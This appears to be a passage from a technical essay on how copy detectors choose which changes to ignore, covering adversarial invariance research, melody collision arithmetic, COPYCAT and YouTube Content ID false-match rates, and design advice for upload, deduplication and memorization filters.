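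As the researchers trained classifiers to tolerate larger changes to handwritten digits, the classifiers agreed with people less and less about the altered digits. The researchers used the MNIST digits, a very simple task, because no other image task had classifiers that resisted sizeable changes. For photographs, they gave examples instead of measurements. In one, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the photograph by exactly the same amount, on a standard distance measure, as adding noise too faint to see.

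A network can also become too invariant when nobody has tried to make it robust. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built a network that runs in both directions. Run forwards, it turns a picture into scores for the possible labels, plus leftover numbers that it doesn't use for classification. They combined the scores from one picture with the leftover numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 categories. A similar attack worked on an ordinary network.

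Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training formula, which rewards a network for finding features that predict the label but not for using the rest. They added one pixel to each training digit, whose position revealed the label. Their network made no errors in training but misread 57% of test digits without the pixel. A new formula cut this to 35% by penalising the network if the outputs it didn't use for classification still revealed the label.

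A copy detector can learn the same kind of shortcut. The COPYCAT classifier that used five singing flags scored well without comparing any music, so it would have treated completely different melodies alike.

### From classifiers to copy detectors

A canonical form can create excess invariance without any training. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying a digit. The rounding makes most small changes harmless, but a picture people read as a 1 and another they read as a 4 can become identical if the pixels that distinguish them round to the same value. The paper's extreme case is a classifier that returns the same answer for every input, which makes it useless even though no change can flip its answer.

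The definitions carry over to copy detection if the oracle becomes a rule for what counts as the same work. But that rule is much less clear than the one for digits. All forty people agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, whereas listeners in the copyright study described earlier agreed with the courts only about 58% of the time. A small error rate can also produce many false matches, because a copy detector compares each query with every work in its index, while a digit classifier chooses among ten labels.

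Later work suggests the trade-off between the two errors isn't fixed. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) separates changes within a given distance into those that keep the true label and those that alter it, which is a better target than ignoring every nearby change. Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, report preliminary gains against both kinds of attack from training that doesn't rely on simple pixel distances. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) still found a trade-off in a network trained on both kinds of example, although some mixtures gave a better balance than others.

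Training on altered copies, which is how many copy detectors are trained, also helped somewhat. When Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers on slightly rotated and shifted digits, the classifiers agreed with people more often on the altered pictures. Classifiers that were also trained to tolerate large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary classifier.

The most direct evidence on copy detectors comes from *Double Down on Defense*, which tests DualShield, a method that slightly changes a picture before publication so that later edits are less likely to break its perceptual hash. DualShield barely affected how often unrelated pictures collided. The rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3% for one hash, fell from 0.1% to zero for another, and stayed at zero for four more. Part of the harm is instead to the published picture's appearance. Unrelated pictures are an easy test, though, so we learn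 little about near-copies such as two phone cases with the same artwork. Another hash in the study, C-PDQ, already had a collision rate of 100% at the setting tested, so it treated all the unrelated pictures as matches.

### Counting melodies

For melodies, we can count how many works an invariance merges. If we ignore rhythm, an eight-note tune is a first note followed by seven intervals. If the first note can be any of 25 pitches, and each interval can be anything from an octave down to an octave up, which is also 25 options, there are 25⁸ possible tunes, or about 1.5 × 10¹¹.

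A detector that ignores the key drops the starting pitch, which leaves 25⁷, or about 6 × 10⁹, distinct melodies. A detector that keeps only the contour records whether each interval is up, down or the same, which leaves 3⁷, or 2,187. For example, the first line of "Twinkle, Twinkle" has three moves up or down, and each could be any of 12 sizes, so 1,728 seven-note tunes share its contour, even when tunes that differ only in key are counted once.

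Real melodies collide far more often than these counts suggest, because composers don't choose intervals at random. Most tunes stay within a scale, repeat notes and move in small steps. The chance that two tunes have the same interval at a given point is the sum of the squares of the intervals' probabilities:

chance of agreement = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

With 25 equally likely intervals, the chance of agreement is 1/25, or 4%. Suppose instead that 20% of intervals are repeated notes, 25% are one particular step up, 25% are one particular step down, and three leaps in each direction are 5% each. The chance of agreement is then 0.04 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 6 × 0.0025, or 18%. These percentages are invented, so the last column of the table shows how strong the effect can be, not the true rate.

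| What the detector keeps | Possible tunes | Chance that two tunes match, with uneven intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pitch and intervals | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 1 in 4.1 million |
| Intervals | 6 × 10⁹ | 1 in 163,000 |
| Contour | 2,187 | 1 in 1,300 |

With the uneven intervals, two tunes are about 37,000 times more likely to have the same intervals than the simple count implies.

A 100-note melody also contains 93 eight-note runs, so comparing two such melodies involves 93 × 93, or 8,649, pairs of runs. If each pair has a 1 in 163,000 chance of matching, about one in twenty pairs of unrelated songs would share a run. A filter that blocked every shared run would find roughly 5,000 matches for a new song in a catalogue of 100,000, compared with about 0.14 under the simple count.

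Even this calculation probably understates the problem, because it treats each interval as independent. Actual melodies follow chords, run up and down scales and borrow from older tunes. Two songwriters who use the same four chords have fewer sensible melodies to choose from, so they can write similar ones without either having heard the other's song.

Ignoring the key multiplies collisions by 25 in this example, but requiring two more matching notes would more than make up for that. Keeping only the contour multiplies them by another 128, which would take about five more notes to offset. Comparing additional information, such as rhythm, would also reduce collisions. If two tunes agreed on each of the seven duration ratios half the time, the 5,000 matches would fall to about 40.

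### Searching over keys and speeds

Instead of discarding the key, a detector can compare the query with each reference in every key, and at several speeds. Twelve keys and five speeds take 60 comparisons per reference. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental match and the index holds 100,000 references, the expected number of false matches per query is at most

60 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 6

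With one comparison per reference, the expected number of false matches would be 0.1. The true number may be below six because a reference that accidentally matches at one speed is more likely to match at the next speed too, and a user would count both as one false match.

Getting back to 0.1 requires a stricter threshold, which misses more copies. Suppose the detector uses 64-bit fingerprints, and each bit independently has a 50% chance of matching between unrelated works. Declaring a match when at most 13 bits differ gives a false-match chance just under one in a million. To make up for 60 comparisons, that chance has to fall to about one in 60 million, so the detector can allow only 10 differing bits. It now recognises copies in all the listed keys and speeds, but misses any copy in which noise or compression has flipped 11 to 13 bits.

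In the earlier example, pitch and tempo could each vary separately from half to double, so the search over recordings needed about 4,900 comparisons per reference. With the same index and the same chance of a false match per comparison, that allows up to 490 false matches per query.

A canonical form mainly saves computation and still produces the extra false matches. For example, two melodies have the same intervals exactly when one matches the other in some key, so comparing intervals finds the same pairs, both true and false, as searching every key.

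### What COPYCAT's scores mean for a catalogue

Koutsikos and colleagues report precision and recall for their detectors of plagiarised music but not the false-match rate, the share of unrelated pairs that a detector flags as copies. Readers can calculate that rate from the precision, the recall and the number of pairs in the benchmark, which has 113,690 that should match and 236,964 that shouldn't.

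The simple threshold on CLEWS distances has a recall of 26.0%, so it finds about 29,560 of the 113,690 true copies. Its precision is 92.8%, so it also declares about 2,290 false matches. Dividing these by 236,964 gives a false-match rate of 0.97%. The trained classifier has a recall of 67.7% and a precision of 84.2%, which give about 14,440 false matches and a rate of 6.1%. For WEALY, which compares lyrics, the rate is 21%.

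The classifier finds 2.6 times as many copies as the threshold but makes 6.3 times as many false matches. That may be a good tradeoff in a benchmark where a third of the pairs are copies, but it's a bad one when copies are rare.

| Measure | Threshold | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False-match rate | 0.97% | 6.1% |
| False matches in a search of 1,000 unrelated songs | 10 | 61 |
| False matches in a search of 100,000 unrelated songs | 970 | 6,100 |
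| Precision if one pair in 1,000 is a copy | 2.6% | 1.1% |

The last row uses the benchmark's recall and false-match rates and changes only how common copies are. With one copy in a thousand pairs, the threshold finds the copy 26% of the time and makes about ten false matches. Switching to the classifier would add about 120 false matches for each extra copy found.

These rates are probably too high for random pairs of songs, because two thirds of the benchmark's wrong pairs were chosen to be hard. Koutsikos and colleagues don't give separate results for the random third. Even if the true rate for ordinary pairs were a thousand times lower, a search of 100,000 songs would still produce about one false match per query with the threshold and about six with the classifier. A large catalogue also contains more close neighbours for any given song than the benchmark, which came from only 70 pairs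 of songs.

A person could check one match per query for a few disputed songs, but not for every upload to a large platform.

### False matches on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with reference files from rights holders. A match can block the video, run ads on it or only track its views, depending on the rights holder's settings (YouTube, *Learn about Content ID claims*). According to a Google patent, the system first looks for a matching recording and compares melodies only if it finds none. This order makes sense because the melody comparison ignores more changes and so has more chances to be wrong.

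In *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft whose figures may change, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) tested YouTube's Content ID by uploading private videos with a blank screen and known music. In 790 of these videos, the music was a classical piece whose copyright had expired, in a recording under a Creative Commons licence that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. None of the 790 should have received a claim, but 359 (45.4%) did.

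These videos received 417 claims. All of them pointed to the wrong recording, though 386 (92.6%) named the right composition. For example, the system might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a 2010 recording by another artist.

Of the 417 claims, 122 were for melodies. Recognising a composition in any performance helps pay the writer of a new song, but Bach's melodies are in the public domain. The same invariance that catches an unlicensed cover therefore produces a false claim against a pianist playing Bach. Matching melodies can't distinguish the two cases, and YouTube doesn't require rights holders to enter a copyright's expiry date.

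The other 295 claims were for recordings, which is more surprising because an audio fingerprint usually fails to recognise a new performance. Two orchestras that follow the same score closely may sound alike enough to match. Someone may also have registered a free recording under another name, so that the fingerprint correctly matched a mislabelled file. Arnórsson and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation applied because YouTube doesn't show the reference files.

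Content ID did much better on 4,000 excerpts from commercial recordings. It claimed 2,186 of them and named the right work in 97.9% of those claims. Many of the other 1,814 were probably missing from its database. It claimed about 90% of the music from the major labels but only about half of the rest. Far more false claims seem to occur because dozens of recordings share a composition, as with famous classical pieces, than because of ordinary fingerprint errors.

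YouTube's dispute figures look reassuring by comparison. Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, and uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%. They won 67.42% of the disputes, or about 8.7 million. When rights holders rejected a dispute, uploaders who appealed won 75% of the time.

None of these numbers is a false-match rate. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a dispute counts as a win for the uploader if the rights holder releases the claim or doesn't respond within 30 days. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 disputed claims, in which the rights holders released eight and the other 21 expired. Some of the expired claims may have been correct, and uploaders can also dispute a correct match because they have a licence or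 think the law allows their use.

A claim that nobody disputes may still be wrong. A test designed to attract no claims attracted them on 45% of its videos, which would be unlikely if only 0.51% of claims were wrong. The test's classical sample is unusual, but it shows that the overall dispute rate can hide a very high error rate for one kind of music. One invalid reference file can also affect thousands of videos, as YouTube warned in a statement quoted in TorrentFreak's *Fewer Rightsholders Use YouTube Content ID But They Flag More Content* (2022).

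Uploaders may also doubt that a dispute will help. O'Brien (2026) reports in *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes* that Murphy Campbell, a folk musician who performs public-domain ballads, found AI-made versions of her recordings on Spotify under her own name. YouTube also accepted a copyright claim against her. According to Rude Vulture, she could dispute it only with Vydia, the company that had filed it, and she didn't expect Vydia to listen.

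## How to choose the transformations

Whether a detector should ignore a change depends on what happens after a match. For example, YouTube's false copyright claims on public-domain recordings came partly from a melody match that works well for new songs. A designer can decide which changes to ignore in six steps: define the use and how much harm each error does, question each transformation, ignore the reversible ones first, test at a fixed false-match rate, base the response on how certain the match is, and retest as people find ways around the detector.

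### Fix the use and the cost of each error

Suppose an upload has probability *p* of being a copy. Blocking it makes sense if letting a copy through would do more expected harm than blocking an original:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

*M* is the harm from a missed match and *F* the harm from a false one. If wrongly blocking a song is nine times as bad as letting a copy through (*F* = 9*M*), the platform should block a song only when it is more than 90% sure the song is a copy. A developer who thinks that deleting a unique web page is no worse than keeping a repeated one can delete a page when 50% sure it is a repeat.

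The probability that a flagged pair is really a copy depends on how common copies are as well as on the detector. With the error rates calculated earlier for COPYCAT, the simple threshold on CLEWS distances reaches 90% only if about a quarter of the pairs it compares are copies. That might be true of songs that somebody has complained about, but never of an ordinary upload compared with a whole catalogue. Koutsikos and colleagues sensibly tuned their detectors to favour precision, but a platform should redo the calculation with its own costs and its own share of copies.

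A platform also has to count other people's losses, or it will set *F* too low. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that platforms went from leaving infringing uploads online to removing lawful ones because they wanted to avoid lawsuits from copyright holders. A record label can make a missed match expensive for a platform, but a musician whose song is wrongly blocked can rarely do the same. The digital rights group EFF calls YouTube "the only game in town" and says creators can't easily take their work elsewhere.

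### Ask three questions about each transformation

The designer then lists the changes that people make to the works and asks whether someone can undo each one after the check. A user can slow a sped-up song back down, as The Verge's test of Suno showed, or flip a mirrored picture again, so an evader loses almost nothing by making these changes. Translating a novel into French is harder to undo, because translating it back does not restore the author's sentences.

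The choice also depends on whether the changed copy still replaces the original for its audience. Kazempourradi and colleagues searched for the smallest change that stopped each audio fingerprint from finding a registered track. For audfprint and Chromaprint, another open fingerprint, the median pitch shift was a quarter of a semitone, the smallest they tried, so a smaller one might work too. A tempo change of 2% was enough for audfprint, and 5% for Chromaprint. Raising the pitch by a quarter of a semitone raises every frequency by about 1.5%, which most listeners wouldn't notice, so the altered track still replaces the original. Whether a copy replaces the original is a narrower test than the legal one of recognisability, since a two-second sample can be recognisable without replacing the song.

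Finally, the designer needs to know how often independent authors would produce matching works once the detector ignores the change. Two bands almost never produce the same pattern of spectrogram peaks by chance, even if the detector ignores speed, unless they use the same stock loop. Melodies match by chance much more often, especially if the detector ignores rhythm, and so do short functions if it ignores variable names. A designer can estimate the rate by comparing works whose authors almost certainly didn't know each other's work, such as unreleased student compositions from different schools.

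The detector should ignore a change if people can undo it and use the result in place of the original. If ignoring the change often produces coincidental matches, that is a reason to ask for more evidence before acting on a match.

### Ignore reversible changes first

Format, speed and key come first on the list because an evader loses nothing by changing them, and because a detector can ignore them and still compare everything else, including every interval in the tune. A detector that keeps only the contour can't compare the sizes of those intervals, only whether the pitch rises or falls.

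Even a reversible change raises the chance of an accidental match, and the designer can make up for this by requiring a longer one. If an invariance multiplies accidental matches by *m*, and each extra note or word agrees by chance with probability *q*, the match has to be longer by

k = ln m / ln(1/q)

Searching twelve keys and five speeds multiplies accidental matches by up to 60. With the uneven intervals from the earlier melody example, *q* is 0.18, so *k* is 2.4 and three more notes are enough to offset this.

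A longer match helps only if the extra notes are hard to predict. In a scale or a repeated loop, the next note is nearly certain, and with *q* at 0.9 the same search would need 39 more notes. A detector should also weigh how rare the matched passage is, by counting the unrelated works that contain it. If 300 unrelated songs share a chord loop, even a long match on that loop is very weak evidence of copying.

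Some works also have closer neighbours than others. Tramèr and colleagues write ε\*(x) for the smallest change to a picture *x* that makes people see something different. A classifier that tolerates changes larger than ε\*(x) will mislabel some altered pictures, and one that tolerates less may still mislabel harmless variants outside its tolerance. Among songs, a twelve-bar blues tune may have an independent neighbour two notes away, while an unusual melody has none within ten. A catalogue could store each song's distance to its nearest independent neighbour and allow less change when that distance is small. This might also help with models like CLaMP3, whose scores aren't comparable between songs. The distances would need updating as the catalogue grows, and the catalogue would need good deduplication first, because an unlabelled copy would be mistaken for a very close independent neighbour.

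### Test each change and each combination

A hit rate means little without a false-match rate, and the designer has to set the threshold on different works from those used to report results. *ArtifactBench* (2026), which evaluates detectors of AI-generated music, sets each threshold on calibration tracks, allowing at most 5% false positives, and keeps it fixed for the test. Tracks that a detector fails to process still count as attempts, so a detector can't improve its score by failing on difficult files.

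The number of independent works matters more than the number of tests. For video, Kazempourradi and colleagues used 500 queries to set thresholds that would let through 1% of unregistered clips, but these queries were altered versions of 20 clips from a few films. On other clips, the same thresholds let through 3.2% to 6.8%. They also calculated that a detector with no false matches would need 3,688 independent test items to bring the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its false-match rate below 0.1%. The same formula gives 368 items for a rate of 1%, a realistic number to collect for blues songs, for example.

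Hidden copies among the supposed non-matches have the opposite effect. The music collection in the same study listed some recordings twice under different numbers. Before the researchers corrected for this, Chromaprint seemed to find only 36.4% of altered copies. Afterwards it found 70.4%, because the threshold no longer had to be strict enough to reject true copies.

An average over many changes can also hide a total failure on one of them. In the next table, from the corrected test, the second column gives the share of copies found across 20 kinds of change, with the threshold set to let through 1% of unregistered queries. The other columns give how often each method ranked the right recording first, with no threshold.

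| Method | All changes | Ten-second music excerpt | Two semitones higher | Simulated re-recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMFP | 86% | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| Chromaprint | 70% | 100% | 1% | 45% |
| audfprint | 66% | 98% | 7% | 85% |
| CLAP | 39% | 96% | 91% | 23% |

NMFP looks excellent on average because only four of the 20 changes altered pitch or speed. An evader will choose one of those four. (Its average may also be a little high, since some of the test music may have been in its training data.)

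Combinations need their own tests because combined changes cause more failures than the separate results suggest. In tests by Singh and colleagues, fingerprints made with the music model MERT identified 98% of clips with added room echo and 87% of clips with background noise. If the two effects were independent, about 85% of clips with both should have been identified, but only 78% were. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,023 tests, so it makes sense to start with pairs that people use together, such as speed changes and noise.

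The non-matches should be the works that the detector is most likely to flag wrongly. For music, that means songs in the same genre by unconnected writers, and separate performances of pieces whose copyright has expired. Each group needs its own false-match rate, because a pooled rate would have hidden that YouTube wrongly claimed 45% of the classical test videos. Quotations and parodies need a third label besides "copy" and "not a copy", because they share material with their source, so matching them is correct but blocking them would be an error.

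### Fit the response to the certainty

A platform can block an upload, license it by sharing its income with the rights holder, credit the source, add a label, or send it to a human reviewer. The cost formula gives each response its own threshold. If a wrong credit line does a quarter as much harm as leaving a source uncredited, the platform can add one when it is 20% sure of the match, but blocking at 20% would be indefensible. Blocking also requires confidence that nobody gave permission and that no exception applies, and a similarity score can't establish either.

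YouTube mostly licenses matched content instead of blocking it. YouTube says "monetize" is the most common policy for music claims, and TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that rights holders chose it for over 90% of all Content ID claims that year. YouTube's transparency report for early 2021 explains that the system can queue a claim when it is uncertain whether to make it. Vertical videos of one to three minutes are an exception to this licensing. Any active claim blocks them, whatever policy the rights holder chose, so a weak match can lead to the harshest response.

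Some people prefer strict blocking to licensing or attribution because some artists don't want their songs reused at any price, and a credit line doesn't pay anyone. This argument is especially persuasive for a music generator, where one upload can become the basis for many new tracks. But false matches do the most harm under blocking, which also removes many uses that rights holders would have accepted. Licensing can do harm too, and EFF objects that Content ID moves large sums from internet creators to music labels and film studios. A reasonable default is to license strong matches, hold the money until any dispute ends, and block only when the match is strong and the owner has refused a licence.

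Appeals should move faster when the response is harsher, and YouTube's process partly works this way. Under YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant has up to 30 days to answer a dispute and seven more to answer an appeal. If the claim blocks the video, the uploader can skip the dispute and go straight to an appeal. But the claimant reviews both, and can reject the appeal and file a removal request, which can lead to a copyright strike on the uploader's channel. An uploader who is right might well give up before then. It would be better for an independent reviewer to decide appeals, at least for blocked videos.

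Sending matches to a person doesn't guarantee better decisions. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak. The higher rate for manual claims could mean that people make more mistakes than the software or that they handle harder cases.

Better matching also can't fix problems with who may use the system. *Out of Tune?*, an earlier summary of the YouTube test by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, attributes most of the errors to YouTube's access rules and calls the matching technology advanced. According to YouTube's 2022 transparency report, over 9,000 partners had Content ID, which can block re-uploads automatically, while more than 2.5 million channels had a simpler tool that detects reuse. Bechtold and colleagues also found that Content ID ignores differences in copyright protection between countries. A platform should therefore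 be able to license or block a song in one country and leave it alone in another.

### Retest as evasions change

Searching for the smallest change that breaks a match is a good routine test, because an evader would do the same. A platform can rerun the test after each update and record the result. If the smallest change is one that listeners wouldn't notice, the detector needs improvement. Weak points also differ between media. Cropping a video to 90% of its width and height defeated most of the fingerprints that Kazempourradi and colleagues tried, but two of them still matched all 30 test clips at double speed.

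Some retests are needed for reasons other than evasion. A growing catalogue produces more false matches per upload, so it needs stricter thresholds. New hardware can also be a reason to retest. The Marr–Hildreth image hash gave different codes on two types of computer for 89% of 200 identical files, and 23 of the files no longer matched themselves across the two. Platforms should have people check random samples of undisputed matches and of uploads that passed, because disputes reveal only the errors that someone contests.

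Whether to publish the thresholds is a harder question. Secrecy does give some protection. With pixel changes of at most 8 brightness levels, attackers who had access to the detectors almost always evaded ISC21 and PDQ. When they instead built changes of the same size using three other networks, they evaded ISC21 10% of the time and PDQ never. (The two tests used slightly different thresholds.)

Evaders can shift a song by a quarter of a semitone and try again without knowing which transformations the detector covers. They can also upload private videos to see which ones the platform claims, as the researchers who tested YouTube did. Keeping the transformations secret also hurts honest users, who can't contest a match if they don't know what the detector compared.

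The score is the least useful thing to publish, because a value like 0.83 means nothing without the network that produced it. A platform could keep the network secret and still publish which changes it ignores, how long a match has to be, and the false-match rate for each genre. It could also play each accused uploader the two matching passages, and limit repeated uploads of nearly identical files. Evaders would learn little from this that they couldn't find out by experiment.

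### A music upload filter

Suppose a platform has 10 million reference recordings, receives 100,000 original songs a day, and decides it can accept ten wrong blocks a day. That allows one false match per 10,000 songs, or an average of one per 10¹¹ comparisons. The platform can test this with 50,000 songs that aren't in the catalogue, which should produce about five false matches at that rate. Kazempourradi and colleagues treat five as the minimum for reporting a rate, because with fewer the threshold may be higher than the score of every non-match in the sample.

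| Change to a registered song | Can a user undo it? | Does it replace the recording? | Do independent songs match? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New format, light noise | Hardly needs undoing | Yes | Almost never | License, or block if the owner refuses |
| Speed, pitch or tempo | Yes | Yes, if moderate | Almost never with a long clip | The same |
| Short excerpt or loop | No | Rarely | Often, with stock loops | Credit the source, or send to a person |
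| New performance | No | Partly | Often, for traditional tunes | License the composition if copyright still applies |
| AI re-creation with new sound | No | Sometimes | Often, at current error rates | Send to a person after a complaint |
| Same chords or contour only | No | No | Constantly | None |

Automatic action is justified for the transformations in the first two rows. A peak-based fingerprint can handle changes in format and added noise, and a neural fingerprint trained on altered copies can handle changes in speed and pitch in clips of ten seconds or longer. The platform should scan songs again before export, as with Suno.

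Covers and re-creations can't go through the same process. Even if the trained classifier's false-match rate of 6.1% on COPYCAT were a million times lower on ordinary pairs, searching 10 million songs would still produce about six false matches for every ten uploads. The platform can instead ask uploaders to declare covers, suggest the composition using version identification, and have the uploaders confirm it. For re-creations, it can wait for a complaint and compare only the two songs in dispute. If a quarter of the complaints are justified, about 90% of the simple threshold's matches will be right, and a person can check every match.

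Some designers would prefer one general detector to this collection of narrow ones. The main argument for one is that separate detectors each add false alarms. *IncrementDET* (2026) recognises AI-generated music with a small detector for each generator and flags a track if any of them responds. If *n* detectors each have a false-alarm rate of α′ and their errors are independent, the overall rate is

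1 − (1 − α′)ⁿ

If twelve detectors each wrongly flagged 5% of human-made tracks and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag 46%. To keep the overall rate at 5%, *IncrementDET* lowers each detector's rate to about 0.43%, so the nine highest-scoring tracks in a calibration set of 2,000 determine each threshold. The detectors tend to make the same mistakes, so this correction is slightly too strict on familiar kinds of music. On music from new sources, the overall rate can still exceed 5%.

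Narrow detectors still seem the better choice for an upload filter. A general detector gives one score, but the platform needs to know whether the match is to the recording, the composition or a shared loop, because each calls for a different response. The detectors also fail on different changes. CLAP recognised 91% of tracks raised by two semitones, which the recording fingerprints mostly missed. It recognised only 17% when moderately loud noise was added, which barely affected the other detectors.

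An extra layer of detection is worth its false alarms only if it catches changes that existing layers miss. When Kazempourradi and colleagues counted a copy as identified if either an audio watermark or Chromaprint recognized it, the share identified rose from 67% to 71%. Neither method worked after a change of pitch, tempo or speed.

### Deduplication and memorization filters

The same questions give different answers when a match deletes a training file or stops a model's next word.

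| Change | Upload filter | Training-data deduplication | Memorization filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Ignore, then license or block | Ignore and keep one copy | Ignore case, spacing and comments, then block long matches |
| Transposition | Ignore, with a longer match | Ignore if nearly everything else is the same, and keep new arrangements | Ignore for melodies, with a longer match |
| Tempo | Ignore, with a longer match | Ignore | Ignore for melodies, and compare rhythm as ratios |
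| Paraphrase | Treat reworded lyrics as new, but still check the recording | Group and label, or keep fewer copies | Don't block automatically, but review long outputs |
| Translation | Treat translated lyrics as new, but still check the recording | Keep and label, especially for translation models | Don't block automatically, but review long outputs |

For deduplication, what matters is whether the model would learn something from the second copy. Whether someone can undo the change rarely matters, because most people who repost web pages aren't hiding anything. A model usually learns nothing new from a transposed song if the training program already shifts every song at random. A small model learns a lot from a translation and a large one possibly much less, as Kazdan and colleagues' gradient measurements suggest, so the right choice may change as models improve. Test questions are an exception.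 Developers should search for reworded and translated versions of a benchmark and remove them even at a high false-match rate, because losing some ordinary exercises does little harm compared with an unreliable test.

A memorization filter should ignore differences in capitalization and spelling, because people can evade it by asking for a passage with those changes and then undoing them. A false match does little harm if the model can choose another word, so the filter can act on less certainty than an upload filter. But it checks every word the model writes, so common phrases can still cause false matches. Requiring a longer match and exempting text that the user pasted in would prevent most of the damage to ordinary answers.

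A filter that blocked paraphrases and translations would also block summaries, reviews and plain statements of fact. But a model that translated an entire novel from memory could replace the book for some readers. Before release, a developer can check for this by prompting the model with the openings of well-known books in several languages and having people read the outputs closest to the books. If the model reproduces a book this way, removing the book from the training data is probably a better fix than making the output filter match more loosely.
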